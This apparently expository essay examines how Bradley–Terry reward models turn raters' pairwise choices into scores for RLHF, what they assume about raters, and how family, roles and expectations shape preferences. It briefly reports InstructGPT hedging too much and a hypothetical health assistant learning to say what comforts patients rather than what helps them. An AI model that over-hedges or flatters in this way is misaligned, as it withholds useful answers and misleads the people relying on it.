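# Bradley–Terry reward models and the assumption of a stable private preference ordering

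## How pairwise comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when people can recognise good output but can't write down a rule for it. With a language model, a program that generates text, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model until it tends to write answers that score highly. To get scores from choices, they usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In this model, the probability of choosing one answer over another depends on the difference between their scores. The model is simple, but it can encourage readers to think of the person choosing as having a fixed,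 private ranking of the answers.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad. Answer A stresses the user's ambitions and describes the job as a rare chance they may regret refusing. Answer B stresses the needs of the user's parents, who are getting older and would have less help at home. Both answers are fluent and factually correct. A rater, a person who compares answers for training data, reads the prompt and both answers and picks A, and this choice is recorded as one comparison.

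*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the standard method for turning such comparisons into a chatbot. It describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text from the internet. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, the team took another 33,000 prompts, had the language model produce four to nine answers to each, and asked raters to rank them. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each prompt yields many comparisons. The last stage needed no human judgements. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers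 more probable. A penalty for drifting away from the imitation-trained model kept the language model from learning to produce odd text that the reward model happened to score well. Developers can repeat the last two stages with new comparisons of the improved model's answers.

The rater in this procedure is usually not the person who asked the question. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to do their best to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and they acknowledged that a rater's guess could differ from the user's intention. In the job-abroad case, the rater has only one line of text and doesn't know about the parents' health or what the user has promised them. The raters in that project agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A reward model trained on some raters' comparisons predicted those raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy and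 other raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy. These results are respectable for this task, but the model still failed to predict more than a quarter of the choices in both groups.

### The formula, the loss and what the scores mean

To prefer A to B is to judge A the better of the two. A preference ordering ranks options from better to worse, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A rater whose preferences break this rule has no ordering. Utility is a number attached to each option so that the preferred option always has the higher number. For many purposes in economics only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 300, 2 and 1. In the Bradley–Terry model the gaps matter too, because the gap between two scores determines how often one answer is preferred to the other.

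Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers to the job-abroad prompt. The formula is

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The expression on the right is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the difference r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and as r(A) rises further above r(B), the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. If A has a score of 1.5 and B has a score of 0.5, the exponentials are 4.48 and 1.65, and 4.48 divided by their sum, 6.13, is 0.731. The model therefore predicts that A wins about 73 comparisons in 100.

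Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the developers compute a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the rater actually did:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When A's score is 1 point higher than B's, the model gives A a 0.731 probability of being chosen. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313; if the rater chooses B, it is −ln 0.269, or 1.313. Training then raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer. That probability is 0.269 when the rater chooses A and 0.731 when the rater chooses B, so if 73.1% of choices go to A, the changes cancel on average and the gap stays at 1. The gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds that A is chosen, ln(0.731/0.269) = 1. It is the same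 whether 73.1% of raters always choose A or every rater wavers and chooses A 73.1% of the time, so the gap alone cannot show whether individual raters have stable preferences.

Adding 100 to both scores gives 101.5 and 100.5, but the difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.731 and both losses are unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't fix the absolute level of the scores. Since both answers in a comparison normally belong to the same prompt, adding 10 to the score of every answer about the job abroad and nothing to those about a soup recipe wouldn't change the fit either. The comparisons measure only differences between answers to the same prompt. A's score of 1.5 is no evidence that A is good advice, and B could be excellent despite its score of 0.5. Developers pick the level by convention; Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the example answers the contractors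 had written averaged zero. Unlike adding a constant, doubling the scores to 3 and 1 raises the probability to 0.881, although the order stays the same.

A reward model cannot rely on a separate score for each answer, as a league table does for each team, because it must score answers that no rater has ever seen. It also has far less data per item, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. A public arena for ranking chatbots had 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 matches per model on average. In reward modelling, an answer is typically compared only once, with one other answer, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. That is far below the number needed to estimate separate scores, which grows at least as fast as N log N. Sports statisticians predict a new team's strength from features such as its players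 or budget, and a version of the Bradley–Terry model that did the same existed by 1973. A reward model uses the text of the prompt and the answer as its features. To build one, developers take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. Answer A gets its score of 1.5 because its wording resembles that of other answers that won or lost their comparisons.

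How much the size of the gap matters depends on the use. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model whose job is to pick the best of several answers needs only to put them in the right order, and that an ordinary classifier can do that without the Bradley–Terry formula; they compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 experimental runs. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty does use the gap. If π₀ is the language model before this stage and β the strength of the penalty, the best attainable model gives each answer y to a prompt a probability of

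π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose A and B were equally likely at the start. With β = 1, the trained model produces A 73.1% of the time that it produces either. With β = 0.1 the odds become exp(10), about 22,000 to 1, and B all but disappears. A mild majority among raters can in this way become a near certainty in the product, and the weaker the penalty, the nearer.

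### Where the model came from

In 1927 the American psychometrician Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that each item a person judges makes an impression of varying strength, and that the person picks whichever item in a pair makes the stronger impression at that moment. He assumed that the variation follows a normal distribution, so he could place items on a scale using how often one beat another. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a way of ranking chess players that is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry formula, though for decades few gave him credit for it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the formula in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It uses a logistic curve where Thurstone used a normal one. With a suitable choice of scale, the two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, and the logistic one is easier to calculate with. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist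 R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to any set of options. Under his version, a person picks each option with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the set, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula when there are two options.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, brought pairwise comparisons into reinforcement learning, on tasks that did not involve language. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the clip that came closer to a goal described in a sentence or two. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. With between half an hour and five hours of human time per task, the system learned most of the tasks without access to the true score. The paper treated reward as "a latent factor explaining the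 human's judgments" and compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points likewise predicts who will win.

In that experiment, Christiano and colleagues also allowed for judgements that fit the scheme badly. Contractors could declare two clips equally good, in which case the comparison counted half for each side, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers left the comparison out of the data. The researchers also assumed that one response in ten is random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better option is. In the job-abroad case, this assumption would lower the predicted probability of choosing A from 0.731 to 0.708, and no gap in scores could push a prediction above 0.95.

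Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019 and then to summarising text, and InstructGPT used it in 2022. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

### Where such reward models stand in 2026

Lambert (2026), who has helped build several openly documented models, still treats the Bradley–Terry reward model as the standard kind in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and writes that developers do most preference tuning with it. But RLHF, which was the centre of the training recipe in 2022, is now one component among several. The fastest growth has been in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program, rather than a rater comparing answers, checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 reasoning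 model, follows a common pattern. It was first trained at length on checkable problems, then in a final round that mixed such problems with general prompts scored by preference reward models. Preference reward models have kept their role for prompts that a program can't check because the answer is a matter of judgement, tone or tact, such as whether to take a job abroad. It is harder to establish how large that role is inside the leading companies because, as Lambert notes, the developers of the most complex models no longer publish their full training process.

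Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. The survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, gives the derivation in compact form. It runs the equation for the best attainable model backwards. If that equation gives an answer's probability in terms of its score, then one can equally well express the score in terms of the probability:

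r(y) = β · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β · ln Z

When this is substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula, the term with Z cancels because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. The resulting loss contains only the language model's probabilities before and after training. If a rater chose A over B, training increases the probability of A relative to B, compared with where they started. The scores no longer appear in the loss, but DPO still relies on the assumption that a difference in scores explains each choice, and Raheja and Pochhi accordingly list it under the Bradley–Terry model. Some related methods do depart from that model. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, for example, uses labels of good and bad on single answers and needs no pairs.

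A generative reward model, by contrast, writes out its reasoning. Given the job-abroad prompt and both answers, it might write a paragraph on what each overlooks and then give a verdict for A. Researchers disagree about whether this improves judgement. Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) say in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that such models are more accurate and more robust than those that output a single number. Lambert reports that they tend to score below existing reward models on the usual tests. The Alibaba team is itself developing generative reward models, which is a reason for some caution, but its own experiments also found flaws in their reasoning. The team compared written critiques with those of human raters and concluded that in 20 to 30% of cases where the verdict was right, the reasoning behind it was flawed. The figure was 26.1% for Gemini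 2.5 Pro, a strong general model of 2025, and 44.2% for one small specialised model. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare all the critiques, including its own, with the human ones, so the figures depend on that model's judgement. Some critiques counted as flawed may have been sound but different from the human one.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to how developers usually train these models. The reward is 1 if the model's verdict matches the rater's recorded choice and 0 otherwise, and with only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by luck. They propose rewarding critiques that resemble a human's, which requires raters to write down their reasons. Most existing datasets record only whether the rater chose A or B.

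## What the model assumes about the person who chooses

Developers who use the Bradley–Terry model to turn comparisons into scores rely on five assumptions. Together, these make it easy to think that a person carries a private ranking of the answers, although that is not one of the five. The examples in the table show how each assumption can fail on its own. They again use the job-abroad prompt, where answer A favours the user's ambitions and answer B the parents' needs.

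| Assumption | An example that violates it |
|---|---|
| A single score ranks the answers | A rater picks A over B, B over a third answer C, and C over A |
| The score is the same on every occasion | A rater picks A on Monday and, given the same two answers on Thursday, picks B |
| The score depends only on the recorded prompt and answer | A rater picks whichever answer appears on the left of the screen, or picks A only when she imagines a young user |
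| All raters share the score | One rater always picks A and another always picks B |
| Departures from the score are independent noise | A tired rater picks the shorter answer twenty times in a row |

### How much a single score requires

Suppose answer C lists practical questions to put to the employer. Raters choose A over B with probability 0.731 and B over C with probability 0.731. The model then leaves no room for a separate finding about A and C. Each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and

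P(A chosen over C) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2)] = 0.881

The same result follows from the odds. They are 2.72 to 1 for A against B and 2.72 to 1 for B against C, and the model multiplies them to get 7.39 to 1 for A against C.

An ordering alone requires much less. The majority's choices form one if A beats C more than half the time. A stricter condition from mathematical psychology requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C, which here means a probability of at least 0.731. Bradley–Terry requires an exact figure, which depends on the choice of curve. Thurstone's normal curve would give 0.891. Suppose raters choose A over C with probability 0.75. Their choices meet both of the weaker conditions, but no set of scores fits them. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores get all three probabilities wrong, predicting 0.67 for A over B,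 0.67 for B over C and 0.81 for A over C.

A reasonable way of judging can also produce no ordering. Suppose a rater compares answers on candour, warmth and practicality, and picks the one that does better on two of the three. She ranks the answers A, B, C for candour, B, C, A for warmth and C, A, B for practicality. A then beats B on candour and practicality, B beats C on candour and warmth, and C beats A on warmth and practicality. She makes the same choices every time, but the best the model can do is give all three answers the same score and put each of her choices at 50%. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that preferences have many dimensions, which a reward model reduces to one number, and that preferences over complex options can be intransitive, or circular, like this rater's.

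Ordinary training data would seldom reveal such a circle. A single pair can't reveal one, because any frequency between 0 and 100% corresponds to some gap in reward. Finding a circle requires at least three answers that raters have compared with one another, and in most datasets each answer is compared with only one other. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank several answers per prompt, but a ranking can't contain a circle. If raters had instead judged A, B and C in three separate pairs, with independent noise and with A scoring 1 above B and B scoring 1 above C, about 13% of the results would have been circular by chance.

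The pairs from one ranking are therefore not independent, which caused a problem for Ouyang and colleagues. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, learning details of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together, but their loss still counts each pair as a separate choice.

### What the formula needs and what the record leaves out

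The formula itself requires only that each answer has a score and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of a choice. Developers assume that choices are independent when they fit the scores, because adding up the losses from separate comparisons makes sense only if, once the scores are known, one choice gives no further information about the next. The assumptions that the score is the same on every occasion, for every rater and in every situation come from the data format, since developers compute the score from what the dataset contains, which is the prompt and the answer. The logistic function would work just as well if the score also depended on the rater's identity and the day of the week.

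A private preference depends only on the person's own evaluation of the options, not on others' wishes, expectations or presence. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term that separates such a preference from any other cause of a choice. The same formula works for chess results, which don't involve preferences between options. The assumption of privacy comes from the comparison record, which omits whom the rater was choosing for, in what role, and in front of whom.

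Three raters might all pick B for different reasons. Anna thinks that parents matter more than careers. Ben would pick A for himself, but he thinks his job is to give advice that the user's family could accept. Carla would also pick A, but she expects the supervisor who reviews her work to favour B. The dataset contains three identical rows. Someone who has only those rows will tend to assume that all three raters preferred B themselves, as Anna did, because the rows include nobody else whose wishes could matter.

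*The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes a minority view in economics that individual preferences are always part of larger social relations, so the accuracy of any model of them depends on the task and its context. Lambert writes that RLHF does not reflect this view. He also mentions behavioural economists who doubt that preferences exist and treat the concept as an indirect way of capturing habits of mind, norms, duties and legal constraints. Even if preferences exist, Ben's and Carla's choices depend on unrecorded context, which collecting more rows of the same kind would not reveal.

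### Three readings of the randomness

The model predicts probabilities, so something must vary from one choice to another. Sun and colleagues spell out one possibility. Each answer has a true score r, each rater adds a personal bias b, and the rater chooses A when

r(A) + b(A) > r(B) + b(B)

On this account, each rater's choice involves no chance. The probability arises because the developers draw the rater at random from a population whose biases differ. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the right, and have the same spread for every answer, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. Normally distributed biases give Thurstone's version. Sun and colleagues add that one can also derive the formula by assuming that chance affects each comparison, as in a chess game that the stronger player happens to lose.

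Randomness in one person's choices can have two sources. A rater with a settled ranking may misperceive the answers, for instance by skimming the paragraph that makes A better. Or the rater's state may change, so that they give more weight to the chance abroad on Monday and to the parents on Thursday, and each choice accurately reflects their preference that day. A 73.1% majority for A could therefore come from misperception, changing states or differences between people, and the score means something different in each case.

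If raters misperceive, the gap measures how easily they can tell the answers apart, and more comparisons will reveal the ranking they already had. If their states change, the gap measures how strong their usual preference is relative to the fluctuations, and the average may not match what they want on any given day. If raters differ from one another, the gap measures how widely they agree. If 99 in 100 raters prefer A without a spelling mistake to A with one, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. That is more than four times the gap between A and B, though few people would consider the spelling more important than the choice between a career and one's parents.

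Asking the same raters again helps to tell these cases apart. If each rater has a fixed preference and 73.1% is a share of the population, each rater should make the same choice both times. If all raters are alike and each varies from one occasion to the next, the two choices should agree with probability 0.731² + 0.269², or about 61%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

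A person who takes her usual side four times in five would produce that rate, since the probability of her giving the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This calculation ignores ties, which the study's five-point scale allowed, and treats all pairs as equally difficult. Ten people are too few for a precise figure, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person's preferences are fixed and choices vary only because people differ. Participants were less consistent when they had first called an answer only slightly better, and the researchers used only the "much better" judgements to test models. Misperception and changing states would both make people less consistent on close pairs, so repeating the question can't distinguish between them.

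A rater may also have no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers neglect this possibility. They grant that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably call this a weak preference and train on it. But survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people also answer questions they have no opinion about, and that they form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

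In PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as showing no preference and 14 as showing a preference constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. These figures cover only the inconsistent cases, and the classification depends on judgements about which exchanges could give rise to a preference. A large change in score also doesn't show that the person would reverse a choice between two answers.

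The PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, bears on the assumption of independent noise. Raters who were less consistent than the median rated the prompts as less harmful, by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would change some close verdicts too, but one would not expect a 13-point difference from errors that cancel out. Part of the pattern may be an artifact of the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

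Adding parameters for each rater and each item to the Bradley–Terry model might absorb such patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such extensions exist, but argue that developers would still need to know whether to discard a response, reword the question or keep the response as a real preference. They leave open whether acting on these distinctions would produce a better reward model.

### Whose judgement a rater reports

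Even a rater with a firm preference may not report it, because raters work under instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater comparing a useful answer that contains a false claim with an accurate answer of little use could rightly choose differently at the two stages without changing their mind. Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to reward answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions.

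Outsiders can rarely check such effects because, according to Lambert, companies normally don't publish the instructions they agree with their data suppliers. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy. NVIDIA has published the rules for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of comparisons. Under these rules, raters mark an answer as "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, or if it follows all the user's instructions and the other doesn't. Large differences in readability and formatting also count. A rater who follows these rules will choose the correct answer even if they find the faulty one more charming. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, by contrast, participants selected the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions did not present more personal answers as better.

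*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to sort these practices by distinguishing three roles a rater can have. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under evidence, they supply information the designers lack, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Under authority, they have some right to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects. The table splits evidence into its two kinds and gives Coyne's suggested question wordings.

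| Role | A suitable question | What disagreement among raters means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | Noise, since the designers' view is the target |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Mostly error, which a majority vote can reduce |
| Evidence about a community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Part of what the developers want to measure |
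| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | A conflict to settle by a fair procedure |

A rater should not report her private preference under extension or on questions of fact. Her preference can count when she is part of a sample from a community, since the community's preferences include hers. Under authority, she uses her own judgement, but on behalf of others. Coyne suggests asking the rater how she would weigh helpfulness against harmfulness as a representative of the community, and her answer might differ from the one she would give as a customer. He also argues that raters have this authority only as a random or representative group, and only if the company has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

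Most published practice falls under extension or evidence. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI tested applicants against the researchers' own rankings and tended to reject those who agreed less than 75% of the time. He quotes Ouyang and colleagues as saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. The quotation is fair but incomplete. It is the second of four caveats, and in the first they say they were aligning the model to their raters' preferences.

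In its early work of 2022, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as a search for evidence. The rules of *HelpSteer3-Preference* fit extension best, since NVIDIA sets the criteria and the raters apply them, although whether an answer is correct is a matter of fact. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* explicitly asks its 87 participants for a personal preference. They are best understood as a sample of possible users, with no authority over anyone.

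Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI told its raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take this as a question about company policy, her own standards or those of the community. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters agree so little, but he has no measurements to support this and calls for experiments on how wording affects raters.

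Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related problem with single words. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each rater can be consistent, so repeating the comparison would not reveal the difference. In the job-abroad case, one answer may well be more informative and the other more supportive, and the dataset would record only that the raters disagreed about which was better.

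### The defence that the model only summarises choices

One can reply that the Bradley–Terry model makes no claim about minds. It condenses a list of choices into scores, as an Elo rating condenses a chess player's results, and developers can judge it by how well it predicts choices outside the list. An online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences warns that the usual derivation, from utilities with Gumbel-distributed noise, builds in assumptions about human cognition that may not hold. But the same formula follows whether one attributes the noise to a person's mind, to the individual comparison or to differences between people, so using it does not commit developers to one account of how people think.

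Sun and colleagues take the defence further, since on their view a reward model r̂ that picks among answers needs only to get the order right. They call this order consistency and define it by comparison with the true score r:

[r̂(A) − r̂(B)] × [r(A) − r(B)] > 0

Such a reward model no longer has to get the figure of 0.881 right, but Sun and colleagues still assume that a true score exists and is fixed. They also assume that raters pick the better answer at least half the time, and more often as the gap in true scores grows. They then prove that a reward model that matches enough of the recorded choices will probably also match the true order.

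The proof requires a match of more than 85%. InstructGPT's reward model fell well short of that, and no reward model could have reached it with the same raters. Their agreement rate of 72.6% implies that even a perfect forecast of the majority's choice would match at most about 84% of individual choices. A reward model can miss the threshold and still have the order right, but the proof doesn't guarantee this for data as noisy as these. If a question has no true order, as may be the case with ambition and family duty, r̂ can only be consistent with the raters' choices.

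The defence holds as long as developers claim only what the method supports. They can say that raters of a certain kind, under certain instructions, choose A over B about 73% of the time, without assuming that any rater has a private ranking. That is enough if they only want to know which of two drafts such raters would choose. Ouyang and colleagues tested a claim of this kind by predicting the choices of raters whose comparisons they had left out of training.

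Reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so it treats the gap of 4.6 over a spelling mistake as worth more than four times the gap between A and B. It thus uses the logarithm of the odds that raters choose an answer as a measure of benefit. Lambert traces the justification for maximising an average score to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It states that if a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, satisfy four conditions, a single utility function represents them, and the person chooses rationally by maximising its expected value. Two of the conditions are that the person can compare any two options and that the preferences are transitive.

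Lambert argues that RLHF meets essentially none of the four conditions, because preferences drift during and after rating and depend on context and framing. This is a sweeping claim, and a model used only to summarize choices does not need the conditions to hold. But developers who average scores as if they were utilities do rely on them, and a good fit to pairwise choices is not evidence that they hold.

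The defence fails entirely when people describe the scores as human preferences or human values. Ouyang and colleagues note that the literature often uses these terms, but they describe their own result more narrowly, as alignment to the preferences of a set of raters who were influenced by their instructions, by being paid and by the people who instructed them. In a post about InstructGPT, OpenAI also acknowledged that its procedure did not guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group.

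*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) uses the word "preference" more freely. It defines a rater's preference function as 1, −1 or 0 depending on which answer the rater prefers, and takes its values for human raters directly from the dataset. It applies the same definition to reward models, so they have preferences too. This notation is harmless because "preference" stands only for the direction of a choice or a score. But it misleads readers who take the word in its everyday sense and conclude that people want whatever scores highly.

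The choice of words also affects who is held responsible for the result. Coyne warns that a company may say its model follows the public's judgement when it has selected and corrected its raters to match its own staff. The public then appears partly responsible for any harm, although the company has kept control. Users can lose out too. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what patients rate as comforting in the moment rather than what would help them over time.

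To support the claim that people prefer A, a developer would have to show that the raters were reporting their own preferences rather than applying a company's policy, that they would choose A again next week, and that they would choose it even if their supervisor never saw the choice. Repeated comparisons and better instructions can supply some of this evidence, but the reward model's loss can't, because it is the same whatever the reason for each choice.

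## Wants that depend on family, role and others' expectations

Even when raters report their own preferences honestly, those preferences may depend on other people, because much of what people want concerns their families, their roles and what others count on them to do.

A preference is relational if its content or strength depends on other people or on the person's relationship to them. Economists long built their models without such preferences. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that people are moved only by self-interest, although he thought most real people were "impure" egoists. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that families, friends, local communities and social classes also have claims on people, which fall between the claims of oneself and the claims of everyone. Evidence that people don't act for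 the good of all therefore doesn't show that they act only for themselves.

Sen also explained why a list of choices hides the difference. Revealed-preference economists take a person who picks x over y to prefer x, and they give x the higher utility. Under these definitions, anyone who chooses consistently maximises her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Inconsistent choices would count against the theory, but when a person later reverses a choice, it is hard to tell inconsistency from a change of taste. Anna, Ben and Carla, the three raters who picked B in the job-abroad case, left identical rows in the dataset for much the same reason.

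### Sympathy and commitment

Sympathy, as Sen uses the word, means that another person's welfare affects one's own. His example is someone who feels sick at the knowledge that others are being tortured. A daughter who is happier when her parents are well looked after has sympathy for them. If w is what an option gives her directly, v is her parents' welfare under it and a is the weight that their welfare has in hers, then

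her welfare = w + a · v

Suppose a job abroad gives her 10 and her parents 2, while staying gives her 7 and her parents 8. She is better off staying if a is greater than 0.5. The formula doesn't include what her parents want her to do or whether they are watching.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that sympathy of this sort can be only a feeling. If a neighbour starts looking after the parents, the daughter is better off for knowing it, though she has done nothing. Sympathy becomes a motive when she helps them to gain from their being better off. Sen calls such help egoistic because she would not give it if it brought her no comfort. In the 2000s, Sen concluded that a theory in which people always pursue their self-interest can accommodate sympathy if it defines self-interest broadly enough.

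Sen first defines commitment as choosing an act that one believes will bring one less welfare than another available act, so a person's choice may not show which option she expects to leave her better off. Someone who feels no worse for knowing about torture, but thinks it wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, acts from commitment. So does a daughter who stays because she believes she owes it to her parents, though she is sure she would be happier abroad, even allowing for her worry about them. If W is her welfare with sympathy included, she chooses to stay although W(stay) < W(move).

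This definition leaves out people who do their duty and happen to benefit from it. Sen therefore adds a broader one, under which a person acts from commitment if she would have made the same choice even without expecting it to maximise her welfare. Peacock notices that sympathy and commitment still overlap. Someone who helps for the pleasure of helping, even though another act would have pleased her more, seems to act from both. He resolves this by classifying acts by the person's reason, so a committed act can go with any expectation about her own welfare. A record of choices alone doesn't show whether someone acted from sympathy or commitment.

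In an everyday example from Sen, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first protests that he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought it was the proper thing to do. *Sen's Apples* uses the story to describe a type of commitment that consists in following social norms.

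A person acting from commitment may even be serving a goal they do not share. In a later essay, *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, Sen argues that living in a society gives people reasons to consider others' goals as well as their own, which may themselves be unselfish. A daughter might think her parents would be better off in a care home but still stay to look after them because they want to remain in their house.

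### Norms and expectations

Some people follow a norm whatever others do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), is concerned with those who prefer to follow it only under certain conditions. On her account, such a person must believe that enough other people follow the norm and that enough of them think she ought to follow it too, perhaps with the threat of a penalty if she doesn't. Take a brother who sends his parents money every month because his siblings do so and think he should. Write E for his belief that they pay, N for his belief that they think he ought to, and ≻ for "is preferred to". Then

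send ≻ keep if both E and N hold; keep ≻ send otherwise

If his siblings stop paying, or tell him he doesn't have to, he would rather keep the money. Another brother might send it anyway because he thinks it is right. The two brothers behave the same way as long as their siblings keep paying and expect them to pay.

Bicchieri also offers a formula for the strength of this motive. It subtracts a penalty from a person's material payoff. The penalty depends on how much that person cares about the norm and is proportional to the largest loss anyone suffers because someone broke it.

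Other people's expectations can affect what someone wants even when no norm is involved. In ordinary game theory, a player's beliefs about others help her predict what will happen, but they don't change how much she values each outcome. In *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989), John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti let utility also depend on beliefs, including beliefs about what other people believe. This allows them to model pride, surprise or disappointment. For example, the same gift can have a different value depending on whether the recipient expected it.

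Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg applied the idea to guilt in 2007. In a simplified form of their model, a person feels guilty to the extent that she leaves someone with less than that person expected:

utility = own payoff − θ · max(0, what the other expected − what the other gets)

The number θ measures how sensitive she is to guilt. Because of the maximum, she feels no guilt when she meets the expectation and gains nothing extra when she exceeds it. "Expected" means "predicted" here, whereas Bicchieri's condition N concerns what others think a person ought to do. Parents who count on their daughter's help will often also think she owes it to them, but they might think she owes it and have no hope of getting it.

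### A daughter who may let her parents down

Moving abroad is worth 10 to a daughter and staying is worth 7. If she moves, her parents get 1 unit of care, perhaps through phone calls and summer visits. If she stays, they get all the care they expect. Her θ is 1, so each unit of care below what they expect subtracts 1 from the option's value to her.

If her parents expect 5 units, moving leaves them 4 short. Moving is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to her, less than the 7 that staying is worth, so she stays. If they expect 2 units, moving leaves them 1 short and is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so she moves. The job, her liking for it and her sensitivity to guilt are the same in both cases. Her choice switches at an expectation of 4 units, where moving and staying are both worth 7.

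Her choice depends on what she believes her parents expect. If they would be content with 2 units but she thinks they expect 5, she stays, and a frank conversation with them could lead her to move abroad. Her choice also depends on θ. A brother with the same options but a θ of 0.5 would move even if he thought their parents expected 5 units, since moving would be worth 10 − 2 = 8 to him.

These expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose that staying always provides 5 units of care, moving provides 1, and the parents think she will stay with probability p. On average they expect 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p units, so moving leaves them 4p short and is worth 10 − 4p to her. If she knows what they think, she stays when p is above 0.75, so parents who are sure of either choice turn out to be right. Two families with the same options and tastes can therefore end up with opposite outcomes, and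 in each case the outcome looks from outside like the daughter's preference.

### Who is doing the choosing
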